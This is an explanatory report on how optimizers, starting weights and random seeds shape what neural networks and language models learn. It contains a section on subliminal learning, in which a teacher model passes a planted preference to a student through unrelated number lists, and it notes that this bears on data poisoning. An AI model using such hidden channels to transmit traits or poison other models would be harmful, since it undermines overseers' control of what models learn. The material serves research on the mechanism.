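Suppose a model learns the price of a coffee, *w*₁, and the price of a bun, *w*₂, from a single order of one coffee and two buns that totals 5. Infinitely many pairs of prices fit this order. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is squared error. Raising the price of a bun changes the total twice as fast as raising the price of a coffee, so the gradient for *w*₂ is always twice the gradient for *w*₁. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient and ends at (1, 2). Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient, so both weights rise at the same speed and end at (5/3, 5/3). A rule that changes only the weight with the largest gradient leaves the price of a coffee at zero and ends at (0, 2.5).

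With small enough steps, all three rules bring the loss to practically zero, but the resulting models predict different prices for a coffee on its own, which is the input (1, 0).

| Update rule | Final weights | Price of a coffee | What is smallest among all exact fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | £1.00 | Sum of squared weights |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | £1.67 | Largest weight |
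| Largest gradient only | (0, 2.5) | £0.00 | Sum of absolute weights |

The loss function doesn't contain any of the quantities in the last column. They come from the update rule alone.

### Smallest weights and widest margins

Gradient descent's result in the café follows from a general theorem. In linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. This happens because each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. The café has one input, (1, 2), so the weights can only move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). Every other exact fit is (1, 2) plus a multiple of (2, −1), which leaves the receipt's total unchanged. Since (2, −1) is at right angles to (1, 2), adding any nonzero multiple of it increases the sum of squares.

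*Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) gives the solution as *w* = *X*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹*y*, where the rows of *X* are the inputs and *y* lists the targets. For the receipt, *XX*ᵀ is 1² + 2² = 5 and *y* is 5, so *w* = (1, 2) × 5/5 = (1, 2). The formula doesn't include the learning rate, but it would include the starting weights if they were not zero.

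Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved a similar theorem for classification in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Suppose the heaviest cat in a dataset weighs 5 kg and the lightest dog weighs 9 kg. Any threshold between 5 and 9 kg labels all the animals correctly. With log loss, the weights grow forever, because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident. The threshold still approaches 7 kg, which is as far as possible from the nearest animals on both sides and is called the maximum-margin solution. An animal's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with its distance from the threshold, so after long training nearly all of the gradient comes from the heaviest cat and the lightest dog. If the threshold is nearer to one of them, that animal contributes more to the gradient, which moves the threshold away from it.

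According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), this result doesn't depend on the starting weights, or on the step size as long as it is small enough. The code therefore ensures that the margin will be as wide as possible for any dataset that a straight boundary can separate, although the data still determine where the boundary goes.

Both theorems are about linear models. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) describes an extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous deep networks, in which doubling every weight multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Lyu and Li also saw margins keep growing in small image classifiers that already labeled their training images correctly. Transformers generally aren't homogeneous, so the theorem is at best a guide for language models.

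### What SGD, Adam and Muon do with a gradient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the simple update rule from the first section to a random batch of examples at each step. If *W* is the grid of weights in one layer and *G* is its gradient on the batch, the update is

*W* ← *W* − *ηG*

For Adam, the two running averages (*M* for the gradient and *V* for its square) and the update are

*M* ← *β*₁*M* + (1 − *β*₁)*G*

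*V* ← *β*₂*V* + (1 − *β*₂)*G*²

*W* ← *W* − *ηM* / (√*V* + *ε*)

The squaring and the division apply to each weight separately. *β*₁ and *β*₂ determine how quickly old gradients fade, and the tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero. The full version also corrects the averages for having started at zero. Without the averages, Adam would divide each gradient by its own size, leaving only the sign. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

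Muon, a newer optimizer from 2024, handles the grid as a whole:

*B* ← *μB* + *G*

*B* = *USV*ᵀ

*W* ← *W* − *ηUV*ᵀ

The middle line, a singular value decomposition, splits the accumulated gradient *B* into patterns, each of which links one combination of the layer's inputs to one combination of its outputs. *S* lists the patterns' strengths. Muon drops *S*, so every pattern in the update has a strength of 1. Real programs approximate this with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, since an exact decomposition at every step would take too long.

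A layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a gradient with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). This gradient is the sum of two patterns, one of strength 9 that responds to the sum of the inputs and one of strength 1 that responds to their difference. SGD's update keeps this 9-to-1 ratio. Sign descent replaces all four numbers with 1, which leaves only the sum pattern. Muon's update, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), contains both patterns in equal amounts.

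Optimizers can differ in more than speed, producing different networks even at the same training loss. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the square root in Adam's update with an adjustable exponent *p*. The update is close to SGD with momentum at *p* = 0 and close to Adam at *p* = 1/2. Comparing small networks at equal training loss largely removed the effect of the learning rate, but *p* still changed which weights received the larger updates. In an image classifier, a higher *p* reduced the loss on most images but could increase it on the hardest ones.

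### Learning features one by one or all at once

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) is the most detailed study of how Muon changes what a network learns. It begins with two-layer linear networks. In the smallest case, the output is *u* × *v* × *x*, and training should make *uv* equal to some target strength *s*. The gradient for each weight has the other weight as a factor, so if both start close to zero, gradient descent barely moves them at first, and then they grow faster and faster. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/*s*.

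Suppose the data contain two patterns, with strengths of 9 and 1. Gradient descent learns the strong pattern in about a ninth of the time it needs for the weak one. Between those two times, the network has learned the strong pattern and almost nothing of the weak one. This tendency to learn simple solutions before complicated ones is called simplicity bias.

Muon doesn't learn strong patterns before weak ones. In spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon, a pattern's learned strength is the product of two factors, *u* and *v*, which both rise at a constant speed. The product therefore grows as *t*² and reaches the pattern's full strength *s* at time √*s*. Two patterns with strengths 1 and 9 grow at the same rate, so the weak one is complete at time 1 and the strong one at time 3.

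To test whether this matters in a nonlinear network, Dragutinović's team trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, using either SGD or Muon. They added one bright pixel to each training image, in a different place for each digit, so a network could get the right label from either the digit or the pixel. Then they tested the networks on conflicting images, such as a 7 with the pixel that belongs to a 6. By the end of training, the SGD network relied mostly on the digit and the Muon network mostly on the pixel. A simple classifier attached to the last hidden layer could recover both features from either network, so both networks had learned both features but differed in how heavily they relied on each.

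The result reversed when the researchers made the pixel brighter. The pixel was then the strongest pattern in the images, so SGD learned it early, and the SGD-trained network did worse than the Muon-trained one on digits without a pixel. Earlier researchers had argued that SGD's simplicity bias makes networks rely on misleading features, and that networks trained with Adam or Muon do this less. Dragutinović and colleagues found that whether this is true depends on how strong the misleading feature is.

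The routing task tests whether a network finds a rule that its training examples share. The task has seven sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven destinations. The network has to turn each number into a particular list of output values, the same for every destination. Each source and each destination has its own layer, and all share one middle layer. Training covers 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs.

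SGD and spectral gradient descent both learned these 14 combinations perfectly. The SGD network also got the 35 unseen combinations right, while the spectral network did poorly on them because it had memorized each training combination separately. A shared solution gets gradients from many combinations at once, so SGD learns it faster than any separate solution. Spectral gradient descent gives all patterns equal strength, which removes this advantage.

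Dragutinović's team found a similar difference in a small transformer that predicted sequences of numbers around a circle of eight. With a step of 2, for example, a sequence runs 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. The training sequences had steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The model trained with SGD predicted sequences with a step of −2 almost as well as those with a step of 2, but the models trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW did not.

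However, the transformer result is fragile. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced squared error with log loss, added layer normalization (which rescales a network's activations), or added the feed-forward layers that ordinary transformers have between their attention layers. Nearly all language models use all three. The experiments were also tiny, taking minutes on a single graphics processor. They show that an optimizer can determine whether a network finds a shared rule, but they are weak evidence that Muon stops large language models from doing so.

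### Rare facts and shuffled text

Giving weak patterns the same weight as strong ones can also be useful. A fact that appears in only a few documents contributes little to the gradient, so SGD's updates mostly reflect more common facts.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) compared SGD, Adam and Muon by training a language model with 160 million weights to answer questions about invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. The training data contained biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared very often and most of whom appeared rarely. All three optimizers reached nearly perfect accuracy on the common people. On the rare ones, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did much better than Adam. Using Muon only for the parts of the network that are thought to store facts, and Adam for the rest, gave almost the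 same benefit.

They also proved a version of this for a single layer that stores many unrelated facts, some common and some rare. If one large Muon step raises the probability of the best-learned fact to nearly 1, the probability of the worst-learned fact is nearly as high. After a similar gradient descent step, the probability of the worst-learned fact approaches zero as the number of facts grows. Adam can do well or badly depending on how the network represents the facts, much as sign descent happened to delete one of the two patterns in the example above.

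Part of Muon's benefit may be speed. Wang and colleagues say it learns rare facts faster, as well as more evenly, than Adam, so a longer Adam run might have narrowed the gap.

Muon helps models memorize useful facts that can't be worked out from a pattern, such as birthdays, but it also helps them memorize worthless material. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) trained models on a mixture of ordinary passages and passages with their tokens in random order, then gave each model 128 tokens from a training passage and checked whether it produced the next token.

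| Optimizer | Correct on ordinary text | Correct on shuffled text | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% | 1.14 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 55.8% | 1.44 |
| SGD | 93.4% | 32.9% | 2.31 |

The model trained with Muon had the lowest loss, but the extra reduction came from memorizing nonsense, and the model did slightly worse than the others on real language. Because the losses differ, this doesn't compare models that fit the data equally well. The result is still consistent with the digit-and-pixel experiment, in which Muon also gave a weak pattern more weight than SGD did. Rare facts and shuffled sentences are both weak patterns, and the update rule can't distinguish them.

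### Equal errors from different functions

The experiments so far used artificial data, for which the researchers knew what the network should learn. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, used stock prices instead. They trained networks with four architectures and three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon) to predict how much the price of each S&P 500 stock would fluctuate the next day. They repeated each combination with thirteen seeds.

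The choice hardly affected error on new data. Of the 66 possible comparisons between combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference. A simple linear model with hand-picked averages had lower error than any of the networks, so the task left little room for one network to outperform another.

The researchers then trained networks from identical starting weights on identical batches in the same order, so that only the optimizer differed. In eleven of twelve comparisons, networks trained with different optimizers made predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs with a single optimizer. The exception was Adam versus Muon in the transformer, where changing the optimizer affected the predictions no more than repeating the training did. Overall, the predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the size of the errors differed by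 less than 0.7%.

Such differences can cost money. Cortesi's team used the forecasts to build portfolios, and two networks with the same architecture earned almost the same return for the risk taken, but one required trading 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5%. The calculation included years that the networks had trained on, so it isn't a test of a trading strategy, but a trader who looked only at forecast error wouldn't have expected the difference.

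No optimizer consistently led to the least trading. SGD led to the least in two of the architectures and Muon in another. A developer could change the amount of trading by switching optimizers, but would have to run the experiment to find out whether it would rise or fall.

### Forgetting, in small networks and large ones

Networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, and the optimizer also affects how much they lose. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three versions of the handwritten-digit dataset, one after another, with the pixels rearranged differently in each. Starting from the same weights each time, they compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. The network trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy on the three versions at the end, mainly because it forgot less of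 the earlier ones.

The network trained with Shampoo also had internal activations with a lower effective rank, so they varied in fewer independent directions. Pascanu's team had predicted this. They think SGD and Adam overshoot and then correct themselves, because they adjust each weight as if the others were fixed, and that these movements use up directions that later tasks need. In a second test, a network learned the digits two at a time. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, even at a lower learning rate, but with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

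These demonstrations used very small networks, and the explanation may not carry over to other settings. In GPT-2, a small language model, Liu and colleagues found that Muon's weight matrices had a higher effective rank than AdamW's (115 against 66 on one measure). Muon's similarity to Shampoo would suggest low-rank networks instead, since the two updates are identical (*UV*ᵀ) when Shampoo uses only the current gradient and Muon has no momentum. Weights and activations aren't the same thing, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be unwise to predict one from the other.

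Liu's team also found that GPT-2 forgot less when it was fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining, whether AdamW or Muon. Llama-2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, also forgot less when fine-tuned with AdamW than with Muon.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) later tested how such effects depend on scale, using nearly 600 pretraining runs on models with 30 million to 600 million weights and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon always gave lower pretraining loss than AdamW. After short pretraining, models trained with Muon also better combined learning the fine-tuning task with retaining what they had learned before, but with more pretraining data, AdamW did better. On a set of math questions, the switch happened at about 320 pretraining tokens per weight in the smallest models and about 10 in the largest.

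They explain this by how much disturbance from fine-tuning a model's predictions can withstand. They take the score of the correct token, subtract the average score of the wrong ones, and divide by the spread of the wrong scores. A prediction with a higher ratio can withstand more disturbance. Muon's ratio was higher after short pretraining, and AdamW's was higher after long pretraining. So switching optimizers had opposite effects on fine-tuned models, depending on the amount of pretraining data.

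Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, got a different result with a model of 1.2 billion weights. They pretrained it on about 160 tokens per weight, far past the point where AdamW should be ahead according to the trend Li and colleagues found. After fine-tuning on a broad mixture of tasks, the model trained with Muon throughout averaged 27.6% on six benchmarks, and the one trained with AdamW throughout averaged 22.0%. Zhao's team measured benchmark scores, while Li's team measured loss on one narrow fine-tuning set at a time together with loss on pretraining text. The reversal may well depend on the kind of fine-tuning.

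Zhao and colleagues confirmed that using the same optimizer in both stages reduces forgetting, but found no clear difference in benchmark scores. They also fine-tuned openly available models that had been pretrained with AdamW. Muon raised the average score of Llama-2-7B from 38.2% to 41.2%, but on the newer and larger Qwen3-14B the two optimizers gave average scores of 78.4% and 78.3%. In reinforcement learning on math problems, AdamW and Muon performed about equally well.

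Muon has also worked at much larger scales. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with it, along with Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens. These models are capable, so losing SGD's simplicity bias evidently doesn't prevent a large model from generalizing. It might still make some kinds of generalization worse, but this is hard to check because, as Dragutinović's team point out, researchers don't yet know how to train large models stably with SGD.

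### Can a developer choose the result?

Developers can sometimes target a property of a model through their choice of optimizer. Pascanu's team describe an optimizer for producing sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero and can be deleted with little harm. It multiplies each weight's update by a power of the weight's own size, so small weights hardly move and training has to reduce the loss mainly through the large ones. This slows training and needs careful tuning, but the developer chooses sparsity in advance, and the data doesn't have to specify it. Under this report's definitions, that counts as targeting, as does choosing gradient descent in order to get a wide margin.

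Pascanu's team concede that changing the architecture could often achieve the same thing. The optimizer is more useful when the architecture is already fixed, as in fine-tuning a large pretrained model.

Sparsity and margins are mathematical properties, but most people care more about what a model predicts. In the café example, the optimizer can control the predictions too. If the developer multiplies the coffee weight's steps by 12 and the bun weight's steps by 7, gradient descent ends at £1.50 for a coffee and £1.75 for a bun. Other multipliers can produce any coffee price between £0 and £5.

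But this works only because the developer knows what is on the receipt and has already decided on the price. If the receipt were for two coffees and one bun, still at £5, the same multipliers would make a coffee cost £2.18. The developer would have to recalculate them for each new receipt, which is hardly easier than typing in the price.

Choosing Muon for a language model gives the developer much less precise control. It makes weak patterns count for more than they would under SGD, but the data determine whether those patterns are rare birthdays, misleading pixels or shuffled sentences. On the present evidence, optimizers influence much of what a network learns and can target a few of its mathematical properties. To target a particular answer, a developer would need to know how strong each competing pattern in the training data is, which nobody knows for the text used to train large language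 models.

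## What do the starting weights and the random seed decide?

An optimizer moves the weights from wherever they start, so the starting point also affects where they end up. Most programs draw the starting weights at random from a bell curve centered on zero. The developer chooses the width of the curve, and a smaller width gives smaller starting weights. The seed determines the particular numbers drawn, and nobody can predict what effect a given seed will have.

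### Large starting weights and lazy training

Suppose a model has two weights, *u* and *v*, and its output is *u*² − *v*². Both weights start at the same value *a*, so the output starts at 0, and training should raise it to 1. Gradient descent raises *u* and lowers *v*, and with small steps their product stays nearly constant. If *a* is 10, training ends at about *u* = 10.025 and *v* = 9.975, so each weight has moved by a quarter of a percent. If *a* is 0.1, training ends at about *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.01, so *u* has grown tenfold and *v* has shrunk to a tenth of its starting value.

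*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) gave the name "lazy training" to cases like the one with *a* = 10. The weights move so little that the model behaves like a straight-line approximation around its starting point:

*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀) + *g*₀·(*w* − *w*₀)

Here *w*₀ is the starting weights and *g*₀ is the gradient of the output at those weights. A lazy network keeps roughly the same features (the quantities it computes from its input) that it got from the random draw, and training only finds a good way to add them up. This happens in ordinary networks when the starting weights are large. When they are small, the network has to change its features to fit the data. Researchers call this the rich or feature-learning regime.

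The two regimes can fit the same data exactly and still make different predictions. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) showed that the size of the starting weights controls the switch between them in a family of simple networks. If each price in the café example is a difference of two squares like the one above, gradient descent gives a coffee price of £1.00 when *a* is 10 and less than 2p when *a* is 0.01.

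### Composing rules or memorizing answers

Later experiments tested whether the size of the starting weights has a similar effect on transformers. In these experiments, the size is usually set by a number *γ*. In a layer with *d* inputs, the starting weights have a standard deviation of *d*^(−*γ*), so a higher *γ* means smaller weights. According to *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025), many default methods use *γ* = 0.5. With 400 inputs, that gives a standard deviation of 0.05, while *γ* = 1 gives 0.0025.

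In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on arithmetic with four symbols. The symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 mean "add 5", "add 1", "subtract 2" and "subtract 8", and each input is a number followed by two symbols. For instance, 40 followed by 1 and 2 should give 46. The training data had correct answers for 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols. For the pair 3, 4, the researchers deliberately used a wrong rule, "subtract 6", instead of the correct "subtract 10". They left out the pair 4, 3.

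Given 40 followed by the symbols 4 and 3, a network that has learned the four operations separately will answer 30, while one that has learned that the order of the symbols doesn't matter will use the rule for 3, 4 and answer 34. Both answers are compatible with the training data. Networks with small starting weights mostly composed the two operations, and networks with larger ones mostly used the rule for the reversed pair. When the weights were larger still and the network was deep, it did badly on new numbers even with pairs it had trained on.

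Zhang and colleagues explain this by the number of separate things a network has to learn. A network with small weights starts with very little capacity and gains more only as the weights grow, so it tends to find the solution that requires the least learning. Learning the operations takes four rules, while learning a rule for each unordered pair takes ten. The networks' attention patterns fit this explanation. In the networks that composed the operations, the first layer combined the number with each symbol separately. In the others, it combined the two symbols first, which gave the pairs (3, 4) and (4, 3) nearly the same internal vector.

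A GPT-2 model showed the same trend on this task. Small starting weights also came with better generalization in more realistic tests of language and logic. But in those tests the researchers also increased weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, so the improvement may not be due to the starting weights alone.

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in ordinary pretraining in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*. Raising *γ* from 0.5 to 1 lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million weights but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. They traced the shrinking benefit to two other parts of the code. The first is a constant, usually 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero when the network rescales its activations. In a wide network with *γ* = 1, the activations' mean square starts at about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the constant is about 50 times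 larger. The second is attention, which tends to concentrate on the first token of a text, and small starting weights make this worse.

Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹² and adding a gate to each attention head restored the benefit. These changes made almost no difference to models whose starting weights were the default size. With both changes, smaller starting weights raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's average score on eight benchmarks from 22.5% to 25.0%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 2.7% to 7.6%. Raising *γ* above 1 worsened the loss, because each layer then changes its input too little early in training.

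Hang and colleagues interpret these results as a gain in reasoning, but the score on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, rose from 8.8% to 13.0%, almost as much as the math score. That doesn't fit well with the idea that small starting weights favor reasoning over memory. The model may just have trained better overall. In the symbol task, at least, the size of the starting weights does influence whether a network composes rules or copies answers, and a developer can predict the direction of the change. The rules, such as "subtract 8", still come from the data.

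### What changes from seed to seed

Models with equal test scores can behave differently. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the seed. The models scored about the same on ordinary test sentences, but very differently on sentences designed to catch shortcuts. A model that relies on shared words, for example, may conclude that "the dentist thanked the plumber" implies "the plumber thanked the dentist". D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem underspecification. The training program and data allow many models that do equally well on data like the training data, and we can't tell from the test scores which of them will do well on other data.

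In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in their loss.

The models agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

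*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between models trained with different seeds, corrected for chance, was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, where two models would agree a quarter of the time by chance, this means they give the same answer to about five questions in eight. Some of the disagreement is probably guessing, since small models don't know many of the answers. Measures of gender bias also varied a lot between seeds, but the researchers attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models.

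*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated the seed's effect on the starting weights from its effect on the data order in a model with 300 million weights, using five runs for each condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, changing both would give about 0.0105. Any small disturbance early in training seems enough to produce most of the variation, almost regardless of its source.

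Larger models may vary less between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seed in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. The probabilities moved apart early in training, then slowly came together in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. They matched better on common words and function words than on rare words and content words. The seed still matters in models with a billion weights. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *DataDecide* that the accuracy of models this size varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points on some datasets, which is enough to reverse a close comparison between two datasets.

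The differences can also stay hidden until somebody fine-tunes the model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a model had to learn the map from these statements. They then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The main test combined cities from both groups.

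The pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Median accuracy was 89% on new examples of the kind the models had trained on. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30% on the mixed test, and only two of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss.

A developer can't fix this by finding a lucky set of starting weights and using it for every run. When Yang and Park combined the starting weights of some runs with the data orders of others, neither the weights nor the order predicted the result alone. They raised two bad models' accuracy on the mixed test to 28% and 27% by training them to copy a good model's internal activations. Training them to copy its outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. But this method requires a good model that has already been trained, so it changes the data as well as the code.

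The developer can also train many models and keep the best. This works only if some seeds produce the desired property and the developer can test for it. Rarer properties require training more models. For example, three of the 278 runs reached an accuracy of 40% or more.

### A preference passed on through numbers

The strongest evidence that starting weights might carry something like a value comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on these lists. None of the lists mentions cats, but after training the student answers "cat" more often when asked for its favorite animal.

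Cloud's team found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It didn't appear when the student came from a different base model than the teacher. The team also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point could matter.

Let *w*₀ be the weights that teacher and student share, and suppose that learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. This changes the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs by about *Jd*, where *J* is a grid that lists how fast each output changes with each weight. The student starts at *w*₀ and tries to match the new outputs. With squared error, its first gradient step is

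Δ = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*

To see whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher, multiply the two movements together:

*d*·Δ = *η*(*Jd*)·(*Jd*) = *η*‖*Jd*‖²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's outputs on those inputs haven't changed. The inputs can be unrelated to cats. But if the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J*, and the two movements need not point the same way.

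*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a small demonstration with handwritten digits. A classifier has some extra outputs that play no part in its training. A student with the same starting weights as the classifier then learns to copy only those outputs, on images of pure noise. The student can still gain some ability to classify digits without ever seeing one.

The theorem covers only the first training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction after that. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher that has moved further gives a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

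The word "initialization" is also ambiguous. In Cloud's language-model experiments, the teacher and student shared pretrained weights, not just the same random draw, so the results couldn't establish whether sharing the random draw alone would be enough.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference from numbers the teacher generated only if the two share an initialization. They added random noise to the weights of a pretrained model and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made the student's change in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. They think the preference affects the numbers through accidental connections in the weights, and that the noise gives the two models more of these connections in common. This is good evidence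 that meaningless structure can strengthen the effect. But the teacher and student always started with the same weights, so the experiment couldn't show that different starting weights would prevent the effect.

### Separating the starting weights from the data

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) makes the missing comparison, between versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that shared their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, both or neither. All of them trained on the same text. Some of the released models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the original ones after the first training step, so the team had to pretrain new models.

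They fine-tuned each teacher on fifty sentence openings such as "My favorite animal is the", always followed by the same animal. The teacher then generated lists of numbers, and a student trained on 10,000 of them. A control student trained on numbers from the same base model without the animal training. The gain is the student's probability of naming the animal minus the control's, so a student at 12% with a control at 2% has gained ten percentage points.

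Many training settings produced no transfer, so Tang and colleagues tried a large number and counted the students whose probability was higher than every control's for the same animal and pair of models. The median gains below include only these students.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain, all animals | Median gain, dogs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points | 49.0 points |
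| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 10.4 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |

Transfer occurred in all four conditions. Even when the models shared neither property, 5,010 students beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 586. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but they did make it stronger in Pythia, even when the researchers compared all the students under matched settings.

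The medians make transfer between different models look more reliable than it is, because they include only students that beat every control, and about three in four students in the last three rows didn't. The difference between 1.9 and 0.8 is also misleading, because dogs produced the largest gains and account for about half of the successful students in the "data order only" row but only a fifth in the "neither" row. For dogs alone, the "neither" row has the higher median. Average gains across all students didn't differ significantly between these two conditions, so there is no good evidence that sharing the data order helps by itself.

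In a second family of models, OLMo-1B, shared starting weights gave no detectable advantage. Among models pretrained on different text, the median gain was 2.1 points with the same starting weights and 2.5 with different ones, compared with 9.6 points for the same model. Preferences also passed between Pythia models of different sizes, which can't share starting weights, and between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

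Sharing starting weights isn't sufficient for transfer either. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with copies of Pythia saved at different stages of pretraining. Teacher and student started out identical at each stage, but transfer stayed weak for much of pretraining, even though the early teachers had learned their preference almost perfectly, and then rose sharply. Transfer evidently depends on something the models learn from text.

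Students may learn links between particular numbers and words. When the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the original gain. OLMo students kept only 5% to 36%, so frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

The team also pretrained Pythia-160M again with its original seed and data order, but on eight GPUs instead of 32. Transfer between the rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same starting weights but different data orders. Changing the hardware changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects rounding, and the small errors build up over 143,000 steps. Repeating a seed may therefore not reproduce the model unless the hardware and software also match.

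The role of the other training code is less clear. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found transfer only when the student trained a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to its weights, with an optimizer such as Adam. Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights with plain SGD, using a much higher learning rate. So neither the adapter nor Adam is essential, although both seem to make transfer easier.

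### An imprecise channel

A student often picks up only a topic from its teacher, not the teacher's attitude to it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers instructed to love cats with teachers instructed to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named cats in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Attitude did matter for the color crimson, which students named as a favorite in 65% of answers when their teacher loved it and only 3% when their teacher hated it.

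The trait that increases most in the student may also differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested 30 traits at a time and found this in 75.3% of cases. The two traits were often closely related. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

In all these language-model experiments, the preference came from an instruction, from training text about the animal or color, or from a direct change to the teacher's activations. The random starting weights contained no preference for dogs, and before pretraining, the token for "dog" is one number among some 50,000. Starting from the same weights as the teacher can help a student pick up what the teacher has learned, which matters for data poisoning, but someone has to give the teacher the preference first.

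## How do code and data compare when a large language model is pretrained?

The clearest effects of optimizers and starting weights appear in small networks and artificial tasks. Pretraining allows a more direct comparison between code and data, because researchers can train some language models that differ only in code and others that differ only in data, then check which change makes the larger difference.

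### Comparing two models token by token

A model with a lower average loss may predict every token slightly better, or it may predict a few kinds of token much better and the rest no better at all. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang and colleagues give a name to the case where the improvement is even. Let *L*(*θ*, *d*) be the loss of a model with weights *θ* on token *d*, which is −log of the probability it gave to that token. Two models with weights *θ* and *θ*′ have relative generalization invariance if

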